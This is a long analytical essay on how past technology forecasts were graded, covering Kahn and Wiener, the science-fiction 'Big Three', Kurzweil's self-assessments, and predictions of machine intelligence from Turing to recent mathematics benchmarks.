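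Albright's explanation is that the cost of computing and communication had been falling steadily while performance rose, a trend already apparent in 1967. Better components made more complex uses possible. Lower costs let more people experiment, and their inventions helped keep the trend going.

Forecasters could certainly have known about the trend in advance. In his Tokyo paper, published the same year as Kahn and Wiener's book, Helmer wrote that the cost of electronic computer components had fallen by a factor of 100,000 in about twenty years, while their speed had risen by the same factor. That is a fall in cost of about 44% a year:

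$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1/20} \approx 0.44.$$

He expected the trend to continue for some time and the world's total computing power to double every year for the next decade. Two years earlier Gordon Moore, an electronics engineer, had predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975.

In 1967, it was harder to know that this trend would last and others would not. The Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 mph in 1903, and an American rocket plane reached 4,520 mph in October 1967. A forecaster looking for long, steady improvements would have found one in aviation too. But no piloted aircraft has broken that record since, and airliners today are no faster than those of 1967. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is useful, but he gave it already knowing which ones had continued.

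Forecasters had some reason to expect more from computing. Smaller components were both faster and cheaper, so engineers did not have to trade speed against cost, whereas faster aircraft burn more fuel and make more noise. A careful forecaster could have made that argument in 1967, but it would have depended on a judgement about causes, like Wells's argument about engines and suburbs, and not on the trend alone.

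People can misjudge what a trend will make possible even when the trend continues. Computers improved about as fast as Helmer hoped, but the intelligent machines he thought very probable by 2000 had not been built. Cheaper components were enough to put computers in every business, but machine intelligence also needed new methods, and falling costs were no guide to when those would be developed.

The computing forecasts may also have been easier. Businesses were already using computers in 1967, communication satellites were in orbit, and lasers were seven years old. All four of the best-rated forecasts extended existing technology, but nobody had ever put a person into hibernation for months. Albright's comparison can't separate the effect of a steady trend from the advantage of starting with technology that already worked.

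### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each of the 100 innovations, one could find a responsible person who would argue that it was very likely before 2000. They added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. Only about 45 did, so he concludes they were hugely overconfident. By comparison, untrained people in laboratory studies who say they are 90% sure of their answer to a fairly hard question are right about 70% to 80% of the time.

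He also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener may have meant that they agreed with 90–95% of the claims that an innovation was "very likely", where "very likely" could be anything from 65% to 90%. He rejects this because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so anything on the first list should have had a probability above 83%.

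That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because it assumes that Kahn and Wiener considered every item on the first list more likely than every item on the second. They may only have been comparing the lists as a whole. They were still overconfident on either reading, though much less so on the milder one. Since 45% of the forecasts came true, giving all of them a 90% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.45, and giving them all a 65% chance would have produced 0.29. Both are worse than the 0.25 for giving every forecast a 50% chance.

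In his essay on the track record of futurists, Holden Karnofsky draws a different lesson from the same 45%. He agrees that past forecasters were often overconfident, but rejects the claim that they couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He thinks people often get 40–50% of interesting predictions right but sometimes present them with far too much confidence, partly because few forecasters at the time stated their uncertainty clearly.

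The distinction is sound, because a reader can correct for overconfidence. Somebody who knew that Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" meant about 45% could still have used their list for planning. The list would be much less useful if everybody had expected its successes anyway, and Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts on the same items in 1967.

The 1964 Delphi study is a partial baseline, since some of its questions resemble items on Kahn and Wiener's list. Its science panel considered a form of hibernation, a "long-duration coma" that would let people travel into the future. The panel ranked this 30th of 31 possible breakthroughs, just after recording information directly on the brain, which had a median date of 2600. Three years later, Kahn and Wiener listed hibernation for months or years as very likely by 2000, and Albright's judges gave it the worst rating of all. But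 the RAND experts were no better than Kahn and Wiener on missile defence, because they also expected effective ground-based systems, by 1984.

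## How Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil were graded

Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein were best known for fiction, but they also made predictions in essays, interviews and popular science books. In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, worked with the research group Arb to collect and grade these predictions. More people have graded the inventor Ray Kurzweil than any of the other three. Their estimates of his accuracy range from 7% to 94%, partly because they graded different predictions and partly because they interpreted the same ones differently.

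### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but weren't famous for being right about it. He remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for it and took the names that came up. Arb ignored their fiction, so it graded them on work that had not made them famous. This avoids much of the selection bias that affects Wells and Watkins, but perhaps not all of it. One reader objected that a novelist whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous would have struggled to remain among the Big Three. Another pointed out that Asimov was hardly an amateur, since he also wrote a great deal of popular science and was well known for discussing the future.

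Arb took about eight weeks. It gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions with pattern-matching software and by hand. Contractors helped score hundreds of predictions as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also judged how difficult each one had been, on a scale that later researchers borrowed for grading by language models:

1. already generally known
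2. the consensus among experts
3. speculative but in line with a trend
4. ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally gave these the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. If a writer's dated predictions were for 40 years ahead on average, an undated one from 1960 would be due in 2000. Without a rule like this, nobody could mark an undated prediction wrong, but it means that many verdicts depend on a deadline the writer didn't set.

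The table covers predictions with a horizon of 30 years or more. "Difficult" means a score of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on easy ones. Clarke got 58% of the difficult ones right and 45% of the rest. This could be chance, because there were so few difficult predictions. It could also be hindsight bias, because the scorers already knew what had happened when they judged difficulty. The top difficulty score was labelled "prescient", a word that fits a correct prediction much more naturally than a failed one.

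Karnofsky also reported results for a stricter category, limited to difficult predictions, with definite dates, about what technology could do. Asimov got five of six right, Clarke six of eleven, and Heinlein none of one. These samples are too small to conclude much from. If one of Asimov's correct predictions were regraded as wrong, his score would fall from 83% to 67%. One of Clarke's successes left the category while Karnofsky was drafting his essay, because Arb had lowered its difficulty score to 3.

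Asimov made some of his best predictions in 1964, when he described the world of 2014. He expected that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in preparation. He also expected telephones with screens for studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books. But he thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road, and that visitors to a 2014 World's Fair, which never took place, would watch life-sized ballet inside a transparent, slowly turning cube.

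Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, perhaps within fifty years. He said people could then do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as they could from London. He was right about the result, although mobile phone masts and undersea cables carry most of the traffic, rather than satellites. In 1950 he correctly expected uncrewed craft to explore the planets first. His wrong predictions included robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983 and, possibly before 2000, huge factories using fusion power to extract metals from seawater.

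Many of Heinlein's successful predictions were safe ones. He predicted that by 2000 there would be no time travel, that humanity would not be extinct and that wars would not have ended. He also wrote that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that medicine would have conquered colds, cancer and tooth decay, so one of his two predictions about colds was certain to be right.

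Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of their criticism, and some readers raised good objections. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net. Arb had marked this correct, apparently because aircraft have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein meant central control of every plane. Arb changed the verdict to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the prediction a plain miss.

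Arb and the reader never agreed about Heinlein's claim that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door" and would be "yours when you pay for it". Arb took "you" to mean an ordinary customer buying a ticket, which makes the prediction wrong. The reader thought Heinlein meant that the technology would be ready if somebody, such as a government, funded it.

### Was the record "fine"?

In *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Arb's report on the project, Leech (2022) concluded that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky called their record "fine". He found Asimov impressive, Heinlein bad and Clarke in between, but admitted he had no benchmark for how many correct predictions would count as good.

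He asked because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. He thought the three writers had put very little effort into their guesses, giving no probabilities and few reasons, yet two of them got nearly half their predictions right. Forecasts of transformative AI draw on surveys of researchers, long reports and training in calibration, so he expected them to be more reliable. Even if nobody could tell whether they were as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's, he thought the possibility of transformative AI would deserve serious attention.

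Dan Luu, the programmer who graded futurists from Wikipedia's list, disagreed with both the scoring and the conclusion. He objected that Karnofsky's hit rates leave out near misses, which are still misses. Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions in one category, so nobody can separate them in the published totals. If all of them were misses, the hit rates would fall to

$$\frac{23}{66} \approx 35\%, \qquad \frac{129}{325} \approx 40\%, \qquad \frac{19}{67} \approx 28\%$$

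for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The true figures by Luu's rule lie somewhere between these and the ones in the table. The change is noticeable but doesn't turn a fair record into a hopeless one.

Luu's other, more serious objection to the scoring concerns predictions that Arb marked right. One was that computers' ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", which could not turn out false. Another was a string of questions about whether computers would make sport too predictable to enjoy. Others were only that an existing problem, such as pollution, would become more apparent. Luu would have refused to grade any of these, the last kind because they were only predictions that a trend would continue. He gave examples but did not count how many such predictions there were, so we can't tell how far the hit rates would fall without them.

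A reader complained that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain but refused to grade those who wrote "may". The reader withdrew most of the complaint after reflecting that a forecaster can express doubt as a probability, which a scorer can check.

Luu also rejected drawing conclusions about AI forecasts from the three writers' records. He argued that adding probabilities to a forecast doesn't improve it unless they come from a deep understanding of the subject. His example was a model Karnofsky had cited to estimate when AI might become transformative. Its answer depended heavily on the future price of computing, and the person who estimated that price was not a specialist in computer hardware.

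In reply, a reader who disclosed being married to the model's author showed that Luu had misunderstood one comparison. Luu thought a sixfold improvement in computing per dollar would raise the model's probability from 34% to 52%, but that increase required a nearly 900-fold improvement. Luu corrected the mistake. The reader also argued that physics and past trends limit how wrong the price estimate could be. The reply weakens Luu's example, but his general point still seems right, since a model's output can't be more certain than its most important inputs.

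For comparison, Luu also graded people who knew a subject well. In 2004, Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon, made nine gradable predictions about computing, and Luu scored them 4.5 out of 9. Michio Kaku, a physicist who said he had interviewed more than 150 scientists for a 1997 book about the future, scored 3% on the part that Luu read. Luu concluded that accurate forecasters have detailed knowledge and study their own mistakes.

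That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Luu chose Yegge because he remembered him as having a good record, and acknowledged that this could introduce bias. Yegge was also mostly predicting five to ten years ahead, whereas many of Kaku's predictions were for 2020. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets, but mainly by betting against other people's dramatic predictions. His method is good at avoiding errors but would almost never foresee a major change.

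### Kurzweil at 86%, about half and 7%

Kurzweil developed reading machines for the blind and early speech-recognition systems. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Its predictions are therefore unusually easy to date, but they have been much harder to count and grade.

| Grader | Predictions | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Correct, or only a few years late | 94% |
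| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or only a few years late | 86% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers, 2013 | For 2009, from the same book | True or weakly true | 30% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | Every part true as written | 7% |

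**Kurzweil's own grades.** The 86% figure comes from Kurzweil's review of his own forecasts, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He judged 115 of 147 predictions entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or two. Without those 12, his score would be 78%. He marked another 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Earlier that year Kurzweil had replied to a blogger who thought seven of the predictions had failed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he then counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them correct or essentially correct. He complained that critics picked out a few failures and ignored the rest. That is a fair objection to a list of seven, but he was also choosing how to divide the text into predictions, what the words meant and how late a prediction could come true and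 still count.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, began by grading ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 himself, chosen at random. He found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. Another reader graded the same ten and thought only one or two were right. Armstrong gave some credit if most of a prediction was correct, while the reader required every part to be correct.

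Armstrong therefore recruited volunteers to grade 172 predictions as true, weakly true, undecided, weakly false or false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false, which gives a hit rate of 48% when the undecided ratings are left out. The claim that Kurzweil was right about half the time is based on this result. But a second group of volunteers, from a separate website, rated fewer predictions favorably, with 30% of their ratings true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

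In 2020, Armstrong organised a similar assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. The 34 volunteers, 24 of whom graded the whole list, made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. About half of the ratings were "false", and false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

The volunteers gave their highest accuracy ratings to the statements that a human underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would remain a major political problem despite strong encryption. They agreed unanimously on only five statements and marked all five false. Most of the five were about virtual reality, including one that telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye.

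Luu pointed out that these percentages are shares of ratings, not of predictions. Most of the volunteers who assessed the 2009 predictions graded only some of them, so predictions graded by more people counted more. He averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions for 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and found that only three, or about 3%, had an average that rounded to "true".

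That rule is very demanding. If 29 of 34 people rate a prediction true and five rate it false, the average is

$$\frac{29 \times 1 + 5 \times 5}{34} \approx 1.59,$$

which rounds to "weakly true". Another reader recalculated the results after removing nine volunteers who had skipped many predictions. The most common rating was "true" for 14 of the 105 predictions, or 13%, close to the 12% of all individual ratings that were "true". Luu's criticism of the method is correct, but for 2019 the choice between the average and the most common rating makes a bigger difference than the uneven ratings do.

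**Luu's 7%** covers a different set of predictions from the 147 behind the 86%, although some of the 2009 predictions appear in both. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded a business-training company with Kurzweil, had written that Kurzweil was right 86% of the time and linked to Wikipedia's list of his predictions. Luu graded that list, which takes predictions from several books, and accepted four of 59. He would accept seven of 62 if he included a few that he had considered too doubtful to grade.

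Luu marked a prediction wrong if any part of it failed. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu found only the book-sized ones, and so marked the whole prediction wrong. Kurzweil had judged a nearly identical sentence "essentially correct", because some music players were not much larger than a credit card. The few predictions that Luu accepted were mostly unexciting, such as continued economic growth without a global collapse.

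### Splitting predictions and measuring difficulty

As with Wells's book, the number of predictions depends on how the grader divides the text. Armstrong first counted 63 paragraphs of predictions for 2009, and later divided the same chapter into 172 statements. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He was wrong about intelligent roads and right about local ones. A strict grader who treats the passage as one prediction gives him no successes. Splitting it gives him one out of two, though only for predicting that local roads would stay mostly conventional.

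Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were quite specific, but he acknowledged that this impression was subjective. Commenters suggested two better tests. One was to give independent graders either a prediction or its opposite, without telling them whose it was. If the shares who agreed with each version added up to more than 100%, that would show that graders tend to accept whichever claim they read. The other was to compare Kurzweil with an ordinary reader of the time. One commenter, who had read the book in high school and marked in the margins which predictions seemed right, offered to look for the copy.

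One of Kurzweil's best-known successes is his 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases early in the 21st century. Only about two million people had Internet access that year, but IEEE Spectrum pointed out that online services were already widespread in France. By 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals of a national system called Minitel to look up telephone numbers, buy tickets and chat with strangers. Kurzweil was right, but he was partly predicting that other countries would adopt the kind of service France already had.

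### Computers in clothes and jewellery

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as watches, rings and earrings. He graded this prediction "correct", a higher grade than "essentially correct". The table shows how the verdict depends on three of his terms.

| Term | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Any device with a processor that serves one person, such as a music player | A computer that can run many kinds of program |
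| Embedded in clothing and jewellery | Carried in a pocket or clipped to a sleeve | Built into the garment or ornament |
| Commonly | On sale and not surprising to see | Worn by a large share of people |
| **Verdict for 2009** | **Right** | **Wrong** |

Kurzweil's evidence fits the lenient reading. He cited phones in shirt pockets, small music players worn like brooches, chips in hearing aids, and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, though the jacket did not come with a computer.

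The lenient reading makes the prediction correct but nearly worthless, because it was already true when the book came out. By 1999 people carried mobile phones in their pockets and wore digital watches. IEEE Spectrum made the same argument about a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over many of their functions, some of his audience probably already had one with them.

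A fairer grader might count computers built into watches, but only if many people wore them. Apple began selling a watch in 2015, and smartwatches were common by 2019, so the prediction came true for watches several years late. The market for computers in rings is still small, and computers in earrings are rarer.

Kurzweil argued that a small delay shouldn't count against him when his critics expected an invention to take decades or centuries longer, or never to arrive. He applied this to his bet that a computer will pass as human by 2029. If it happened in 2033, he would lose the bet but still consider his vision essentially correct. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a technology is coming at all, but it is less helpful for deciding when to start a project. Yet Kurzweil says he began studying trends to time his own inventions better, because he believes most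 inventions fail through bad timing.

### Extending exponential trends

Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He plotted how many calculations a fixed sum of money could buy, starting with the machines that counted the 1890 US census. Improvement in any one kind of machine eventually slows, but he argued that engineers then look for a replacement, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and that the overall trend therefore continues. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology in this series.

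If performance doubles every $T$ years, then after $t$ years it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/T}.$$

Small differences in the doubling time $T$ lead to very large differences in growth over time. Over 20 years, doubling every two years gives a factor of about 1,000, while doubling every year gives about a million. Kurzweil also believed that $T$ was getting shorter, because people use each generation of technology to design the next. He calls this "doubly exponential" growth.

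The basic trend in computing did continue. Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and by 2008 a graphics card costing about $200 could do so. Luu objected that peak speed is a poor measure of what a computer can do, but by that measure the forecast was about right. Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

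Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009. The fastest machine that year had a peak speed of about 2.3 quadrillion, and an IBM machine reached 20 quadrillion in 2012. His figure was nearly nine times too high for 2009, but the forecast was only three years early because supercomputer speeds were growing so fast.

The further acceleration did not happen. For 2019, Kurzweil predicted that a $4,000 computer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second, which is 5 quadrillion for every $1,000. Ignoring inflation, that is 5,000 times his figure for 2009, so performance would have had to double every

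$$\frac{10}{\log_2 5{,}000} \approx 0.8 \text{ years},$$

or about ten months. After inflation, $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $6,000 in 2019. That would buy five or six of the best consumer graphics cards, which could together perform about 75 trillion ordinary calculations per second, over 200 times too few. (Less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for many AI programs, narrows the gap.) Luu remembers that engineers in the late 1990s already expected faster growth to be temporary, and that lecturers taught this to undergraduates. Kurzweil had looked at the shape of the curve and not at what engineers knew about the chips.

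Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy was much worse. In 2001 he wrote that people were adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and that within ten years they would be adding more than a year, so a person's remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged. Luu found that life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil could have seen from a graph of life expectancy since 1950 that the rise was roughly linear or slowing.

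A rough calculation shows how much he was asking of medicine. An adult's risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give people the death rates of those eight years younger, and add about eight years to life expectancy. To add one year of life every year, death rates would have to fall by

$$1 - 2^{-1/8} \approx 8.3\%$$

a year. In the United States they fell by only about 1.5% a year between 2001 and 2011, after adjusting for age, and life expectancy rose from about 77.0 to 78.7 years.

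In his 2010 review, Kurzweil still argued that medicine was becoming an information technology and would improve exponentially like the others. He pointed out that the amount of genetic data was doubling every year while the cost of reading DNA halved. Both figures measure inputs to medical research, and cheaper sequencing doesn't speed up clinical trials or guarantee that a drug works.

Patrick Dixon, another futurist whom Luu graded, similarly misjudged the effects of a trend. In 1998 he was roughly right that telephone lines would become cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have large numbers of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones and broadband instead.

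Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 look better now than they did to his graders. He expected computers to create their own art and music. Luu marked this wrong for 2019, but AI programs now produce both. Two other predictions, about remote teaching and remote meetings, came true for a time in 2020 because of the pandemic.

Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039. Most of the predictions should be true by 2029 if Kurzweil tends to be ten years early, or by 2039 if he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does.

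## Predictions of machine intelligence since 1950

Kurzweil has bet that a computer will pass as human by 2029. The English mathematician Alan Turing devised the test behind this bet, and in 1950 he also made one of the first dated forecasts of machine intelligence. In Turing's "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, a computer with a memory of a billion bits (about 125 megabytes) would play so well that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

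He gave some of his reasoning. He guessed from estimates of the brain's storage that a billion bits would be enough, and he expected engineers to be able to build such a memory. Filling it would be harder. Turing wrote about 1,000 bits of program a day, so 60 people working for fifty years could produce

$$60 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9 \text{ bits},$$

as long as they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, and suggested building a simple machine and teaching it like a child.

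By 2000 a good home computer had about as much memory as Turing had asked for, but no program could play the game that well. In 2014 a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats, which meets Turing's threshold if one accepts the disguise. The result was much clearer in 2025, when researchers in San Diego had people talk to a human and a language model at the same time. They mistook the best model for the human 73% of the time. Turing was 14 to 25 years too early. He also greatly underestimated the memory needed, since one of the two models that passed stores 405 billion numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits. But he was right that people would have to teach the machine instead of programming it line by line.

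Turing expected a harder version of the test to take much longer. On the radio in 1952, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

### Simon and Newell's deadlines

By 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American founders of AI research, had built a program called the Logic Theorist that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a 1957 talk, and he and Newell published them in 1958.

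| Prediction for 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules exclude it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved a conjecture in algebra in 1996, after about 60 years of human attempts |
| A computer will write music that critics consider to have real aesthetic value | In 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook a program's piece for Bach |
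| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not true, though many psychologists came to describe thinking as information processing |

All four predictions missed the ten-year deadline, and the first three took about forty years. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. Few people outside algebra had heard of the 1996 conjecture. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a widely known problem about prime numbers from 1859.

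Chess mattered to these researchers because they thought skill at it was representative of intelligence in general. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a history of the field that describes their belief that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue later showed that this was wrong. It examined about 200 million positions a second but could do nothing except play chess. Even if Simon and Newell had been right about the date, that would have been poor evidence for their broader expectations.

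Simon's broadest forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. It was wrong by either date. AI models can now do much of people's desk work, but robots still can't do many kinds of physical work.

### How optimistic were the early researchers?

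Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate the optimism of this period, which he thinks peaked between 1956 and 1973. Simon's twenty-year forecast is one of his examples. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that employers would use machines where the gain was greatest and people elsewhere. He expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on meeting face to face.

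This context affects the meaning of the economic forecast more than that of the technical one. Simon did say that machines would be *capable* of any work. But his ranking of jobs has proved much more accurate than his date, since machines could write reports before they could work on an ordinary building site.

Muehlhauser's other main example weakens the popular story much more. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also described a robot as roaming the corridors when it could barely get down a straight one, and misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's own published forecasts were less specific. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but none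 had done so when he died in 2016.

Some early researchers were very optimistic. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, wrote in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. He thought such a machine would then design a better one and set off an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 his estimate for a machine far beyond any human was 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimates were all 16 to 24 years away when he made them.

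A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the whole field thought. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years, or after 2022. The typical respondent therefore did not expect it before 1992. However, the survey followed several disappointing years, and nobody ran a similar one in 1960. Muehlhauser also points out that most early AI papers made no forecast, and that people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

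After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a near-term possibility. Companies spent billions of dollars on AI in the 1980s, but mostly on "expert systems", programs that followed specialists' rules for narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn each other against promising too much again.

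### Dreyfus, Taube and Shannon

The early sceptics varied just as much in quality. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that machine intelligence conflicted with Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much stronger case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser expected to dislike it but came to think Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with explicit rules. Taken literally, many of those claims are false, since today's language models run on digital computers. Dreyfus also scorned chess programs, and he lost a game to one in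 1967.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the most useful forecast of the three. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of machine whose components worked in groups, with no describable job for any single one. That is a fair description of the neural networks that later did both. In 1963 he wrote, also correctly, that he expected no spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within a decade or two. But he gave no date for success, and he hoped for remarkable advances from the programming methods that Dreyfus attacked.

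Muehlhauser thinks he would have found Dreyfus's report convincing in 1965, but admits he can't be sure because he already knows what happened next.

### Always twenty years away

Good's estimates fit an old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested that claim against 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range and the median answer of any survey.

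Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the 95 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. They found that 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the others (39%) expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had placed AI about as far in the future as the rest did. They concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else.

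They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts has not held up. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced it to mistakes in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The public data did not say who was an expert, which was a warning sign. Ten years after the correction, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, still quoted the finding.

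The twenty-year pattern doesn't depend on those labels. In the two groups combined, 34 of 95 predictions (36%) were for machine intelligence 16 to 25 years away. But the collection is a doubtful sample of opinion. Muehlhauser classified 65 forecasts in it that individuals had made and found that 46 came from the field's founders, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong's rule also gives a survey of 67 scientists the same weight as one journalist's guess.

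Some of the pattern also has an innocent explanation. People who expect AI in 150 years seldom publish a date, and those who expect it in three years are probably busy building it, so most published predictions fall in between. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that when predicted dates are spread over a century, many individual forecasts must be wrong, but the collection as a whole may still be informative.

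Armstrong and Sotala's most lasting point may be the distinction between what they called grind and insight. People can often estimate how long a job will take if it needs only more work and money, but not if it needs a new idea. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later examined five famous AI predictions in detail, including Dreyfus's, and again found that experts were generally overconfident.

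### Mathematics and coding ahead of schedule

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of insight, and doubted that anyone could estimate when it would be solved. It was solved fourteen years later. By then, forecasters had for some time been making the opposite mistake to Simon's, underestimating progress, particularly in mathematics and programming.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Median forecast | Actual |
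|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | AI researchers, 2016 | 2026 | 2021 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | AI researchers, 2016 | About 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worth publishing in top journals | AI researchers, 2016 | About 2060 | 2026 |
| Solve half of MATH, a set of school competition problems | Paid forecasters, 2021 | 2025 | 2022 |
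| Reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI specialists, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |

The 2016 forecasts come from a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and several colleagues. The date they predicted for the Putnam was about 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. The third forecast was for AI that proves such theorems routinely and without help. On a strict reading, that may not have happened yet, but it will certainly happen before 2060.

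The forecast about MATH is especially instructive because it covered less than a year. In August 2021 the best model solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50%. They had apparently extended a slow trend, and could not have known how much it would help to train on more mathematical text and let the model write out its reasoning.

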